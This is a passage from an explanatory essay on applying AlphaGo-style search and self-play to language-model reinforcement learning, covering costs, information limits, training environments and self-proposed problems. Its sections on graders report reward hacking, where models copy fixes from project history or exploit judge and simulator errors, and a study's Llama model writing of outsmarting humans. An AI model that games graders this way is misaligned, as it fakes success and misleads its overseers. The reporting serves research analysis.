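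The proof also helps explain why the search does badly with few simulations. When the eleventh simulation reveals that C is good, C has only one of the 11 visits, or 9%, while the exact solution already gives it 57%. Grill and colleagues built a version of AlphaZero that uses the exact solution, and it outperformed the original on Atari games and simulated control tasks. The difference matters most when each simulation takes a lot of computation, as it does for a language model.

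Tree search can't fix wrong values. Eric Jang, who rebuilt AlphaGo, told Dwarkesh Patel about one way values can go wrong. If the program always resigns lost games early, its training data may stop including finished boards, and the network can forget how to judge them. Those errors then spread back through the tree. Silver and colleagues had AlphaGo Zero play out 10% of its games without resigning, to check that it wasn't giving up games it could have won. They also tested each new network in a 400-game match, and used it to generate training games only if it won more than 55% of them.

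AlphaGo Zero was rated 5,185 with search and 3,055 without it. The 2,130-point gap implies that the network alone would win about one game in 200,000 against the full program. Yet the network alone was nearly as strong as the complete 2015 version of AlphaGo, which used search on 176 graphics chips and was rated 3,144. Training had taught the network much of what earlier searches had found.

The gap measures only how much search helps during a game, because the network rated 3,055 had also learned from searches during training.

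### One target per move or one reward per answer

Jang explains the benefit for training by imagining two equally good Go programs that play 100 games of 300 moves each. One program wins 51 games because it happened to find a single better move. If training reinforces every move in the games it won, that one useful example is mixed in with thousands of moves that made no difference. Averaging over millions of games would eventually reveal the useful move, but most of the effort would go into cancelling noise.

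AlphaGo Zero avoids most of this problem because it has a target for every move, even in games it lost. Jang compares this to correcting a self-driving car that has drifted off the road, because there is still a right way to steer from there.

A language model trained by policy gradients is in the first situation, because its reward doesn't identify a better alternative at the point where a solution went wrong.

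### Learning Go without search

If a program could learn Go equally well from results alone, the lack of search would matter less for language models. Liu and Wang (2026), in *Mastering the Game of Go with Self-play Experience Replay*, tested this with QZero, which started from random weights and never used search. Its network estimates the value of every move in a position. During training, the estimate for a move is adjusted towards

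$$r - \sum_{a'} \pi(a' \mid s')\,Q(s',a')$$

where *r* is the reward, which is zero until the game ends, *s′* is the position after the move, and the sum is the value that the opponent can expect from replying there. (The full formula also has a term that encourages varied play.) A move is worth whatever the opponent loses by it. Results at the end of the game therefore spread back to earlier positions one move at a time, using games that the program has already played. QZero never has to try a move and take it back.

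Training the network on its own estimates was unstable at first. In three attempts, the network eventually gave every move the same value and never recovered. Liu and Wang then added an initial training stage in which the network learned directly from final results, and all three further attempts succeeded.

QZero trained for five months on seven RTX 2080 Ti graphics cards, using one to play games and six to train the network. It reached 5-dan on an online Go platform, a strong amateur level, with an estimated Elo rating of 2,000 to 2,100. Liu and Wang call this comparable to AlphaGo, meaning AlphaGo's policy network playing without search, which they rate at about 2,200. They rate top professionals at 3,600 to 3,800.

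Search is therefore not necessary for learning to play Go well from nothing, but QZero's results don't show whether a program can become superhuman without it. QZero was still improving steadily when training stopped, and it used far less hardware than AlphaZero. Nobody has trained the two methods with equal computing power, so it is unclear which is more efficient. QZero was far too weak to test whether a program without search would find strategies that professionals had missed.

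OpenAI Five beat the Dota 2 champions without search, which is better evidence that search isn't always needed. However, its hand-written rewards helped it learn which actions were useful.

### Why the Go method is hard to use on text

Jang gives two reasons why AlphaGo's search is hard to transfer to language models. The first is that visit counts would be of little use for comparing options. In Go, 1,600 simulations can return to the promising moves many times. A language model could write the next sentence of a solution in so many ways that it would almost never write the same one twice. If 1,600 simulations produce 1,600 different sentences, each sentence gets one visit and an equal share of the total.

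If each move were a single token, the search would try the same moves repeatedly, but a 10,000-token answer would then be a game of 10,000 moves, most of them trivial. Jang adds that the selection rule might be too greedy at this scale, favouring obvious thoughts that are true but don't help solve the problem.

His second reason is that values are hard to learn. *DeepSeek-R1* explains that a partial answer is hard to judge because a reasoning model often reconsiders what it has written. An answer with a mistake in its third paragraph may still end up correct. The longer the answer, the less its first part helps predict the result.

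An experiment in the same paper fits this explanation. DeepSeek-AI compared its own training method, which needs no value network, with PPO, a common method that uses one. The model did considerably worse at mathematics when trained with PPO's usual setting. PPO nearly matched DeepSeek-AI's method after DeepSeek-AI changed the setting so that training relied on the final reward rather than on the value network's estimates of later steps. The value network was also about as large as the language model, so it added a lot of computation.

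DeepSeek-AI tried tree search early in the development of DeepSeek-R1 and abandoned it. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), which reconstructs the project's decisions, gives two reasons. First, there were exponentially more possible continuations than in chess, so DeepSeek-AI limited how many the search could try at each point, which could leave the model stuck with a mediocre approach. Second, the value model that guided the search was hard to train, so the model couldn't keep improving through repeated rounds of search. These reasons are close to Jang's, and they come from people who had built the system.

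Tree search may still work for language models despite one failed attempt. *DeepSearch* (2025) used tree search in a language model's reinforcement learning by treating each block of 256 tokens as one move, with up to 64 moves per solution. Longer blocks made the tree narrower, so the search was less likely to find a correct solution. Blocks of 256 tokens gave the best balance of coverage, stability and compute use.

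Tree search is also expensive for language models. *Towards System 2 Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) describes a search on one mathematics problem that estimated the value of each partial solution by having the model finish it repeatedly. One tree used up to 20 million tokens, cost about $100 and took up to half an hour, whereas each of AlphaGo Zero's searches took 0.4 seconds. At $100 per tree, one search for each of the roughly 333,000 questions in DeepSeek-R1-Zero's training would have cost about $33 million.

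Jang thinks looking ahead may return in some other form. He expects it to suit a business negotiation less well than mathematics, where people can back up and try another route.

### Sampling and filtering

The simplest substitute for tree search is to sample many answers, keep the correct ones and train the model on them. Like tree search, this is a policy-improvement operator. A model that solves a problem 25% of the time would do better if it learned to reproduce only its correct answers.

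Filtering doesn't favour one correct method over another. Suppose the model solves a problem with a standard method 20% of the time and with an unusual, more elegant one 5% of the time. After filtering, the two methods make up 80% and 20% of the remaining answers, so the standard method is still four times as common. The filter also can't keep a method that the model never tries. A method that the model uses in only 1 of every 1,000 answers will appear in a group of 16 less than 2% of the time.

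Tree search partly shares this limit, because its exploration bonus also depends on the policy's probabilities. But it can build a series of moves that the policy would rarely play together, checking the value after each one, whereas sampling has to produce the whole series by chance.

Bhaskar and colleagues' chess model, QUEEN, used a stronger version of this substitute. It trained on combined analyses of several moves, so its training targets could be better than anything it would have written in one attempt. Its improvement over seven rounds is strong evidence that expert iteration can work for a language model. However, it had Stockfish to judge every answer, and few fields have an equivalent.

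### Long reasoning as a learned search

A second possibility is that language models already search when they reason at length. Dwarkesh suggested this to Jang, pointing out that models try an approach, notice that it isn't working, and go back and try another. Jang agreed that they manage something like human reasoning without an explicit tree.

In *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) examined this kind of search directly by having 27 language models play four-in-a-row on a board with four rows and nine columns. The game is less common online than chess, so the models are less likely to have memorised good play. For the 14 models whose full reasoning was available, the researchers used GPT-5 to turn each of 9,696 reasoning traces into a tree of the moves the model considered.

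Models with larger trees won more games. GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, built larger trees and won more often at high reasoning effort than at medium effort. The weights were the same, so the extra reasoning must have caused the improvement, although the additional text may have helped in ways other than search.

The trees were shallow. The models' deepest lines averaged 1 to 3.5 moves, counting both players' moves, compared with four to six for people in earlier research on the same game. Models that considered more first moves did better, but looking further ahead made no measurable difference after controlling for the number of first moves.

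Chen and colleagues then tried to predict each model's choice from its tree. One formula worked back from the ends of the lines, assuming each player would choose their best move, as a proper search would. A second scored each candidate move only by the position immediately after it. The second formula predicted the choices better for every model they analysed. When the two disagreed and one was right, the second was right 1,236 times and the first 512 times. Deleting paragraphs from the reasoning gave further support for this result, because early moves affected the choice much more than later ones.

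The models therefore wrote out some deeper lines but made little use of them. This fits Shen and colleagues' finding that RL barely deepened their chess models' search. The results cover open models such as DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-235B, because developers of the leading proprietary models publish only summaries of the models' reasoning. Stronger models may search differently, and a model may plan better in mathematics, which it has trained on far more, than in an unfamiliar board game.

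Even if a language model learned to search well, it would have only part of what AlphaGo Zero had, because it would still receive a single reward for the whole answer.

### Search in a proof checker

Formal mathematics removes several of the obstacles to tree search. In the proof checker Lean, a proof consists of *tactics*, short commands that turn the current goal into simpler ones. AlphaProof searches a tree in which each node is a state of the proof and each branch is a tactic (*Lectures on AI for Mathematics*, 2026).

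The search had to change because a tactic can split a goal into several parts that all need proof, whereas a Go player needs only one good move. To prove a statement for every whole number by induction, for example, AlphaProof would have to prove it for the first number and also prove that if it holds for one number, it holds for the next. The tree marks such points as *AND nodes*, where the search has to succeed on every branch.

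The rest closely follows AlphaZero. A network suggests tactics and estimates how promising each state is, and the visit counts at the end of the search give an improved policy. The network first learns from a large amount of code and mathematical text, then from its own proof attempts.

Both of Jang's objections are weaker for proofs in Lean. Tactics are short, and Lean rejects those that don't work, so the search can return to the same few options. A partial proof is also easier to judge than a partial answer in English. Lean has already checked each step, so the proof can't contain a hidden mistake, though it may still lead to a dead end.

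AlphaProof and a geometry system, AlphaGeometry 2, together reached silver-medal level at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad (*Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search*, 2026). *Aristotle* (2025) describes a system that reached gold-medal level on the 2025 problems. The system searches for proofs in Lean and uses informal reasoning to propose intermediate results and translate them into formal statements.

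These results show that language models and tree search can work well together when a program can check each step, but not how much of the success came from the search. AlphaProof also translated large numbers of problems into Lean for training, and it kept training on the particular problem it was trying to solve. AI systems have since produced computer-checked proofs of much harder results, but a checked proof alone doesn't show whether tree search was used to find it.

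### Teaching a language model from a game search

Another approach is to train a language model on the results of a game program's search. In *Self-Play Search Distillation for Large Language Model Reasoning*, Molfetta, Kwan and colleagues (2026) trained programs similar to MuZero on four simple board games, including Connect Four and a simplified Othello. These programs ran 50 simulations at each decision. A separate program turned the result into text that compared the chosen move with an alternative and, where possible, gave the opponent's reply. It checked every line against the rules of the game.

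The method that worked best gave the language model a target at every token. The model wrote its own answer to a game position. A frozen copy of the model, which could also see the text from the search, then calculated probabilities for each next token in that answer. Training moved the model towards the copy's probabilities. These targets provide much of the information that a single final reward lacks about which part of the answer to change.

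Molfetta and colleagues also ran a comparison that kept the same training method but took its examples from a program that followed simple rules without searching. The scores below are averages over six mathematics benchmarks, although none of the training examples were about mathematics:

| Model | Before | Trained on simple rules | Trained on search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 24.1 | 33.9 | 36.6 |
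| Qwen3-8B, long reasoning off | 48.3 | 51.0 | 51.4 |
| Qwen3-8B, long reasoning on | 74.9 | 74.9 | 75.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 19.5 | 19.3 | 19.2 |

Of the 12.5 points that Qwen3-4B-Base gained, 9.8 came without any search. The training may mostly have taught the base model to work through a problem in order and give its answer in the right format. Qwen3-8B gained almost nothing when it was already reasoning at length.

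The case for search is stronger in games. On 15 games that weren't in the training data, Qwen3-4B-Base won 15% of the time before training, 35% after learning from the simple rules and 45% after learning from search. These percentages are all multiples of five, so they could come from as few as 20 scored games, in which case the difference between 35% and 45% would be two wins. Qwen3-8B with long reasoning improved from 53.7% to 55.8% with the simple rules and to 62.7% with search.

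Training the models to copy the search text directly was much less reliable. For Qwen3-8B with long reasoning, the share of attempts that gave a legal move in the new games fell from 100% to 31%. Training on the model's own answers avoided this drop, probably because it corrected the model in situations it had reached itself.

Search distillation leaves out the second half of expert iteration, in which the improved network strengthens the next search. The game programs that Molfetta and colleagues used don't change as the language model learns from them, so the training targets never improve.

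## Simulators, the cost of attempts and the supply of reward

A game program can practise on millions of games because each one costs little, the rules decide the winner, and a copy of the program serves as the opponent. When a language model practises software engineering or office work, a single attempt may cost several dollars, and someone first has to build the task and a way to grade it.

### What one attempt costs

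AlphaGo Zero spent 0.4 seconds on each move, so a 200-move game of Go would have taken 80 seconds. To finish 4.9 million games of that length in three days, it would have had to play about 1,500 at once. The games would have contained roughly a billion positions, each with two training targets, one from the search and one from the game's eventual winner. For AlphaZero, Silver and colleagues used 5,000 chips to generate games and only 64 newer ones to train the networks.

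In his interview with Eric Jang, Dwarkesh puts the total computation for training AlphaGo Zero at about 3 × 10<sup>23</sup> arithmetic operations, far more than for any other AI system of its time. Barnett and colleagues estimate that the RL stage of DeepSeek-R1 took 6 × 10<sup>23</sup>, only about twice as many.

Each game was cheap, though. If Dwarkesh's figure covers the 40-day run, in which AlphaGo Zero played 29 million games, a game took about 10<sup>16</sup> operations. The research group Epoch AI assumes that chips run at 5–20% of their peak speed during RL for language models. At 10% of peak speed, one Nvidia H800 chip would finish a game in under two minutes. If the chip rents for $2 an hour, the game would cost about six cents.

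For language models, the cost of an attempt depends mainly on how much text the model writes. In *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025) use a price of $15 per million tokens, the price users paid for Grok 4's output at the time. They estimated that a typical software task in RL training took about 100,000 tokens and expected this to reach 500,000 within a year. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, gives figures for mathematics and long agent tasks in *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025). The table applies the $15 price to all these figures. The last column shows the average cost per success if the model succeeds once in 1,000 attempts.

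| Attempt | Length | Cost | Cost of a 1-in-1,000 success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Game of Go, AlphaGo Zero | 200 moves | $0.06 | $60 |
| Competition mathematics problem, DeepSeek-R1 | 23,000 tokens | $0.35 | $350 |
| Software task, 2025 | 100,000 tokens | $1.50 | $1,500 |
| Software task, forecast for 2026 | 500,000 tokens | $7.50 | $7,500 |
| Long agent task | 1,000,000 tokens | $15 | $15,000 |

The last row is the least certain. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, let OpenAI's o3 use about 16 million tokens per task, including the text it read. Ord guesses that o3 wrote about a million of them. Writing a million tokens at 100 tokens a second would take nearly three hours.

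The $15 price includes the seller's profit, so training costs a developer less. Costs also vary widely between models. Paper Instruments' *Ultramarine 1 Flash* (2026) reports that a task from the company's own set of office tasks cost $8.19 with Claude Fable 5 and $0.13 with Ultramarine, which scored higher. A company's test is likely to favor its own model, but even a much smaller price difference would allow many more attempts for the same money.

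Training also needs several attempts at each task, because it works by comparing them. Erdil and colleagues assume 64 attempts of 500,000 tokens each, which would cost $480 per task. They also assume each task is used five times across different training runs, for a total of $2,400. They take the 64 from DeepSeek-R1, but DeepSeek-R1-Zero generated 16 answers per question. With 16 attempts, the total would be $600.

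A language model's attempts also go out of date quickly. Beren Millidge, chief technology officer of the AI company Zyphra, points out in *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) that training often becomes unstable when the attempts come from an older version of the model. Old data is easier to reuse when training game programs. Jang took positions from old games, searched them again with his latest network and trained on the new results.

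### How much one result can teach

Information theory sets a limit on what a model can learn from a pass or a fail. The unit is the *bit*, the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. If a model succeeds with probability *p*, the result of an attempt carries on average at most

$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

bits. If the model sees the correct answer instead, it receives −log<sub>2</sub> *p* bits, which is larger the less likely it thought that answer was. The average number of attempts needed for the first success is 1/*p*.

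| Chance of success | Bits from pass or fail | Bits from seeing the answer | Average attempts to first success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 in 10 | 0.47 | 3.3 | 10 |
| 1 in 100 | 0.081 | 6.6 | 100 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.011 | 10 | 1,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.00018 | 16.6 | 100,000 |

If each attempt has a 1-in-1,000 chance of success, failure is expected, so it teaches the model very little. There is also a 37% chance that 1,000 attempts will all fail.

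In self-play, both players are equally good, so each wins about half the time and the result of a game provides close to one bit of information, whether both play at random or both are superhuman. A game against a much stronger or weaker opponent would provide almost none. Self-play keeps the players evenly matched without anyone having to choose suitable opponents.

The two players don't have to be equally strong for a game's result to be informative. If one player wins 55% of the time, the rate a new version of AlphaGo Zero had to exceed to replace the old one, each result still carries 0.99 bits of information. At a 75% win rate, which corresponds to a gap of about 200 Elo points, each result carries 0.81 bits.

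The result of an evenly matched game carries one bit of information, but a player may learn less than that from it. Two people betting on coin tosses each win half the time, and neither gets any better. KataGo's games against itself were just as even, but they left it vulnerable to the ring attack because both sides misjudged the same positions. AlphaGo Zero had another advantage besides even games, because it learned from both the result and a target that its search produced for every move.

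### Ord's and Dwarkesh's arguments

Ord compares how much information a model can receive per token in pretraining and in RL. Picking one token out of about 100,000 takes about 16 bits, so the model can receive at most that much from each token at the start of pretraining. Ord estimates that this falls to about 3 bits later, because the model can then predict most of the text. As a check, he estimates that GPT-4 has enough weights to store about 3 × 10<sup>13</sup> bits and that it trained on about 10<sup>13</sup> tokens, which also gives about 3 bits per token.

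An RL attempt at a hard mathematics problem gives at most one bit for more than 10,000 tokens, and a long agent task gives at most one bit for about a million. Ord concludes that the move from pretraining to RL cut the information available per hour of training by a factor of between 1,000 and 1,000,000. The problem gets worse as tasks get longer. (In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Ord argues separately that performance improves slowly as developers add computing power to RL.)

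Dwarkesh adds a second problem in an essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast. He splits efficiency into two parts:

$$\frac{\text{bits}}{\text{computation}} = \frac{\text{attempts}}{\text{computation}} \times \frac{\text{bits}}{\text{attempt}}$$

Ord points out that long tasks reduce the first part. The second part is also tiny for most of training if the model starts out weak. Dwarkesh assumes, based on how language models usually improve, that each tenfold rise in the success rate takes about the same amount of computation. A model that starts at 1 in 100,000 then needs five such rises, and each result carries less than half a bit during the first four. The few successes also come at irregular intervals, which makes training unstable.

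Dwarkesh uses this to explain why RL on language models seems mostly to bring out abilities the pretrained model already had. He thinks self-play was so productive in games because an equal opponent keeps the success rate near one half.

Ord thinks RL is excellent at learning one narrow task in great depth, and gives Go as an example, where a program passed the human range without slowing down. But he expects RL to make models less broad. Pretraining covers thousands of subjects that nobody chose to test, so early language models kept surprising their developers with new abilities. Ord expects fewer such surprises as RL becomes a larger part of training. On this view, new strategies are most likely to appear in the areas that developers train on.

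### Why counting bits can mislead

DeepSeek-R1-Zero became far better at competition mathematics using very little information about whether its answers were correct. At one bit per answer, its 5.3 million answers provided at most about 660 kilobytes of this information, less than the size of many phone photos.

Millidge once accepted Ord's argument but now thinks it overlooks how relevant the bits are to the task. Most of what a model learns from predicting text has nothing to do with solving the problem at hand. It might learn, for example, that one mathematician writes "hence" where another writes "so". The single bit at the end of an RL attempt records only whether the attempt worked. As evidence, Millidge notes that a model trained to copy its own successful answers improves less than it does with RL, even though copying provides a signal for every token. If only the number of bits mattered,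 copying would work much better than RL.

Ord anticipates part of this objection. He says his figures are upper limits, that a model may not use all the information it receives, and that much of the text on the internet is worth little. Dwarkesh also accepts that the bits from RL are more valuable, but replies that they are still scarce when the model rarely succeeds.

The two formulas also leave out the number of possible answers. If a model answers a yes-or-no question and learns that it was wrong, it knows the right answer as surely as if someone had shown it. If there are 100,000 possible answers, learning that one of them is wrong barely helps. The disadvantage of RL is therefore greatest in open-ended problems, where a new idea is one of a vast number of possibilities.

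Millidge agrees with Dwarkesh that RL needs a strong pretrained model. RL from scratch provides information so slowly that he compares it to filling a cave with a trickle of water. A pretrained model already has most of what it needs, so a small amount of well-targeted information can make a big difference. Developers now often add a stage called *mid-training*, in which the model learns to predict text similar to the work that RL will later reward, such as records of agents using software. This makes early successes in RL more common. In a panel discussion that 张 reports in *我们距离RSI还有多远？* ("How far are we from RSI?"), Millidge estimated that mid-training gets a model about 80% of the way to its final form. Another panellist, Charlie O'Neill, said that a model's success rate on a single task can rise from 0.5% to 90% during RL.

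This answers the objection that RL is too inefficient to work, but it doesn't help much with discovering new strategies. Millidge says that language models don't yet have to explore, because pretraining has already given them a huge range of things to try, and developers fill any gaps with better examples. But developers can't write examples of a strategy that nobody has found. If a new strategy combines familiar steps, a model might already try it in 1 of every 1,000 attempts, and RL could then find it and make it common. If the probability is one in a billion and each attempt costs $1.50, it would cost about $1.5 billion, on average, for the model to try the strategy once.

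### Training environments and what they cost

Developers need tasks that the model completes sometimes but not always, and they increasingly buy them. The tasks are sold as part of an *environment*, which also includes a place to act, such as a copy of a website or a folder of code, and a grader for each task. Barber and Denain, who interviewed or corresponded with 18 people in this business for Epoch AI in early 2026, describe a copy of Airbnb in which an agent has to find the cheapest two-bedroom listing for certain dates and a grader checks its answer.

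Most interviewees who discussed prices put a task at $200 to $2,000, though unusually complex software tasks could cost $20,000. A simple copy of a website cost about $20,000, while one interviewee estimated around $300,000 for a good copy of a complex product such as Slack. Buyers paid four to five times as much for exclusive use of an environment.

Anthropic had reportedly discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over a year. At $200 per task, $1 billion would buy five million tasks, about the number of games that AlphaGo Zero played against itself in three days. A task is worth more than a game because the model can attempt it many times, but the model stops learning from a task once it has mastered it. AlphaGo Zero, by contrast, always had a slightly stronger opponent to play next, at no cost beyond the computing power.

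Erdil and colleagues, whose company Mechanize would benefit from high task prices, argue that developers shouldn't economise on tasks, since a cheap, badly made task wastes the computing power used on it. In August 2025, they predicted that developers would be paying a few thousand dollars per task within about a year. The early 2026 price range was mostly below that.

People do much of the work in this industry. Mercor, one of the largest suppliers of training data, had revenue of $614 million in the first half of 2026, about 91% of it from AI model developers, according to 茄子 (2026), in *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”* ("The AI 'data factory' behind OpenAI and Anthropic"). It pays about two-thirds of its revenue to the experts who do the work. Not all of that revenue came from environments, but Mercor has moved further into them by buying a startup, according to Dina (2026), in *Mercor eyes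 a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune*. Barber and Denain's interviewees said that finding experts was easier than managing them and checking their work. One worry was that contractors were using language models to write the tasks.

The Chinese technology publication 硅星人 reports prices of 1,000 to 3,000 yuan (about $150 to $440) for one record of a person using software, and about 10,000 yuan for a complete record of a piece of work (*AI 数据公司凶猛*, "The fierce AI data companies", 2026). Buyers have also become more demanding. According to the same article, some developers now train models with and without a supplier's data to see whether it helps, and blacklist suppliers whose data is messy.

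Learning from scratch is still practical where a fast simulator exists. *Lessons from reaching level 6 in Craftax* (Cornelisse, September 2026) describes an agent that started from random weights and reached 71% of the maximum score in Craftax, a game of exploration and survival. It needed 20 billion steps. If each step had meant waiting one second for a website to respond, the steps would have taken about 630 years in sequence, or more than three weeks with 10,000 copies of the website running in parallel.

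### The gap between simulated and real work

An agent trained in a copy of Airbnb learns how the copy behaves, which may differ from how the real site behaves. Roboticists call the resulting loss of performance in the real world the *sim-to-real gap*. The gap was small in an example from Lee (2026), *This robotics concept helps explain the jaggedness of frontier capabilities*, in which the company Figure used only simulation to train a robot to walk, and the real robot could then walk without any changes. The method works less well for many other tasks, and Lee thinks similar gaps help explain why AI has changed programming and mathematics much more than law or sales.

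Some of the gap comes from poor workmanship. A researcher told Barber and Denain that many copies of websites are so full of bugs that they are useless. Some companies also don't let agents practise on the real website. Amazon, for example, has blocked most AI agents from its site. A harder problem is that the designers of a simulation have to know what matters. In a simulated sales job, someone must decide how customers respond to an unusual offer. If nobody has ever made that offer, the simulated response is a guess, and an agent that seems to find a new sales strategy may only be exploiting a mistake in that guess.

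A learned simulator might reduce the work of building all this by hand. A language model could play the customer, or predict what a website would show after a click, and developers could restart it from any point. The simulator's mistakes would add up, though. If it predicts each step correctly 99% of the time, only 37% of 100-step attempts will be free of errors. Training would also favour plans that exploit those errors, as Karpathy's model learned to write nonsense that its judge scored highly. MuZero's learned model worked well partly because the system kept playing real games, which exposed the model's mistakes. A simulated customer would likewise need regular correction from real customers.

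In *The RL Environment Land Grab*, a talk at the machine-learning conference ICML, the investor Brian Zhan goes further and calls environments that people design "gameable by construction". He prefers companies that learn from the physical world, such as Periodic Labs, which tests new materials by experiment. A designer's false beliefs about chemistry don't change how materials behave in a real experiment, so the results are trustworthy, but each attempt takes more time and money than in a simulator.

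Mathematics is the main exception, since a proof that is valid in training is also valid in practice. Code is in between, since a program runs the same way in practice as in training, but one that passes the tests may not do what users need.

In Dwarkesh's *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement* (2026), Millidge said that if AI hadn't transformed the world by 2036, his default explanation would be a lasting sim-to-real gap. Models would do well at tasks that people could turn into training environments, but at little else. He thinks this is unlikely because RL already improves models somewhat on tasks they weren't trained on.

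### Graders that models can fool

The people Barber and Denain spoke to worried most about *reward hacking*, in which a model gets a high score without doing the task. In a software task, a model may search the web for the solution or find a programmer's fix in the project's later history. Environment builders find and close such shortcuts over many rounds. Models had come to hack less over the previous year, but buyers still treated resistance to hacking as the minimum requirement.

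Graders can also be wrong without any cheating. 硅星人 reports that OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified, a well-known test made from real software bugs, and that a check of 138 of its tasks found serious problems in 59.4%. This figure doesn't measure how often models exploit faulty tasks, and the rate for the whole benchmark may be lower if the check concentrated on suspicious tasks. Still, the benchmark is called "Verified" because people had already screened it for quality.

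Even a small grading error rate matters when success is rare. Suppose a grader passes every successful attempt and 1 in 100 failed ones. If the model succeeds half the time, 99% of rewarded attempts are real successes. If it succeeds once in 1,000 attempts, only 9% are, and training will mostly reinforce failures. The hardest problems, where a new method would be most valuable, therefore need the most reliable graders.

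A grader can also reject a good solution because its designer expected a different one. For example, a software test that checks for a particular way of organising the code would penalise a model for finding a better way. Go avoids this problem because a win counts the same whether the moves were strange or normal.

### Partial credit and graded difficulty

Rewarding partial progress can make a hard task much easier to learn. Suppose a task has ten steps, the model gets each one right half the time, and one mistake ruins the attempt. The model will succeed once in 1,024 attempts on average, and a pass-or-fail result will provide about 0.011 bits of information per attempt. If the grader instead reports how many steps the model completed before its first mistake, each result provides about two bits, roughly 180 times as much.

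A simulator that can return to any situation helps even more. If the model can go back to the last correct step and try again, it needs two tries per step on average, or 20 in total, instead of about 1,000 attempts at the whole task.

Ord is cautious about how much partial credit will help. A score with many decimal places could in theory carry 32 bits of information, but he doubts that a model could use more than a few. Each extra check also gives the model something else to exploit, and the grader must be able to recognise a correct step, which is easy for a formal proof that software can check but hard for an essay or a business plan.

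The bigger drawback for discovery is that partial credit usually rewards the strategy people already know. OpenAI Five's points for collecting gold made learning faster, but a team that had found a way to win while ignoring gold would have lost some of those points. A reward based only on the final result would not have penalized that team.

Paper Instruments has tried RL on work that has no clean check, such as legal chronologies and reports for investors, by designing a separate reward for each task. Its model beat the open model it started from by an average of 4.1 points across six benchmarks. The gain is useful, but these rewards reflect what people already consider good work, so they are a poor way to find something people would initially underrate.

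Graded difficulty keeps the final reward but changes which tasks the model attempts. Barber and Denain's interviewees wanted the model to succeed on a new task at least 2–3% of the time, or at least once in 64 or 128 attempts. Large groups help at that level because, at a 2% success rate, a group of 16 attempts has only a 28% chance of including a success, while a group of 128 has a 92% chance. One interviewee suggested mixing tasks with success rates of 0%, 5% and 30%, because some of the impossible ones become possible as the model improves. They also said that developers might drop a task once its success rate reaches about 70% and move on to harder ones.

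This does by hand some of what self-play does automatically. It works as long as someone can supply a steady series of tasks, each slightly harder than the last. Near the limit of human ability, fewer people can write such tasks or check the answers, and they charge more. Developers would avoid much of that expense if a model could write its own suitable problems.

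## Whether a language model can set its own problems

Since 2025, several research groups have trained language models on problems that the models write themselves, which is the closest equivalent to self-play outside games. One copy of a model, the *proposer*, writes a problem, and another copy, the *solver*, attempts it several times. The solver is rewarded for right answers, and the proposer is rewarded for problems that are neither trivial nor impossible for the solver. As the solver improves, the proposer has to write harder problems to keep earning rewards.

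### Rewarding a good problem

Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, give the proposer the reward

$$r = 1 - 2\left|\,p - \tfrac{1}{2}\,\right|$$

where *p* is the solver's success rate. If the solver always fails, *p* is 0 and the reward is 1 − 2 × ½ = 0. If it succeeds half the time, the reward is 1 − 0 = 1. If it always succeeds, the reward is 0 again. This pushes the proposer towards problems that the solver gets right about as often as a game program beats an equal opponent.

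*Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) instead uses a reward of 1 − *p*, where *p* is the solver's success rate, but gives nothing for a problem the solver never gets right. A success rate of 0.5 earns 0.5, and a success rate of 0.1 earns 0.9, compared with 0.2 under the first formula. This favours problems the solver can only just solve, but also bad problems that it occasionally gets right by luck.

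Both formulas need to know which answers are right, and this is where the systems differ most.

### Letting code or game rules decide

Absolute Zero builds its problems from short Python programs. Suppose the proposer writes a program that doubles a number and adds 3, and chooses the input 4. Running the program gives 11. The solver may have to predict the output from the program and the input, find an input that produces 11, or write the program from examples of its inputs and outputs. Python gives the right answer however odd the program is, as long as its output is the same every time. Zhao and colleagues ran each program twice to check this.

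Training started from one example, a program that returns its input unchanged. The average score of Qwen2.5-7B-Coder, an open model with 7 billion parameters, rose from 40.2 to 50.4 on tests of mathematics and programming. The final score was 1.8 points higher than that of the best similar model trained on problems people had collected. After 200 training steps, models with 7 and 14 billion parameters were still improving on tests of the skills they had practised, while one with 3 billion had levelled off.

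Learning to write better problems contributed surprisingly little, and most of the gain came from practising on the kinds of problems the model could already write. In a separate comparison using the general version of the 7-billion-parameter model, training only the solver raised the score from 39.8 to 45.4, while training both roles raised it to 46.8.

Python also checks only the model's answer, not its reasoning. Zhao and colleagues found that a Llama model trained this way occasionally wrote worrying things as it worked, including that its aim was to "outsmart all these groups of intelligent machines and less intelligent humans".

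*SPIRAL* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) stayed closer to AlphaZero by having a language model play games against itself. The games were tic-tac-toe, a simple negotiation game and Kuhn poker, which uses only three cards. The rules determined the winner, so no proposer was needed. Over 400 training steps, Qwen3-4B-Base improved from 34.0 to 44.5 on eight tests of mathematics, science and general knowledge, though it had trained only on games. Training on Kuhn poker alone raised the score to 43.4, while training the model to copy 25,000 games played by a larger model raised it to 39.7.

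Training was unstable at first because one side of a game can have an advantage. If the first player usually wins, the updates keep reinforcing whatever the first player did. SPIRAL therefore keeps a running average of the results for each side of each game and subtracts it from the reward. Without this correction, the model gradually stopped writing out its reasoning after 200 steps.

SPIRAL could hardly have discovered a new strategy in two of its three games, because people already know how to play tic-tac-toe and Kuhn poker perfectly. Liu and colleagues were looking for reasoning habits, such as working through a problem case by case, that would help on other tasks.

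### Letting the model decide

R-Zero has no outside check on its answers. The solver answers each question ten times, and the most common answer counts as correct, so the "success rate" in the formula is the share of answers that match the most common one. In each round, the proposer writes 8,000 questions, and the solver trains on those where three to seven of its ten answers match.

This raised Qwen3-4B-Base's score on seven mathematics tests from 42.6 to 49.9 over three rounds. In a fourth round its score fell sharply but stayed above where it had started. A smaller model, with 0.6 billion parameters, began to decline after the first round.

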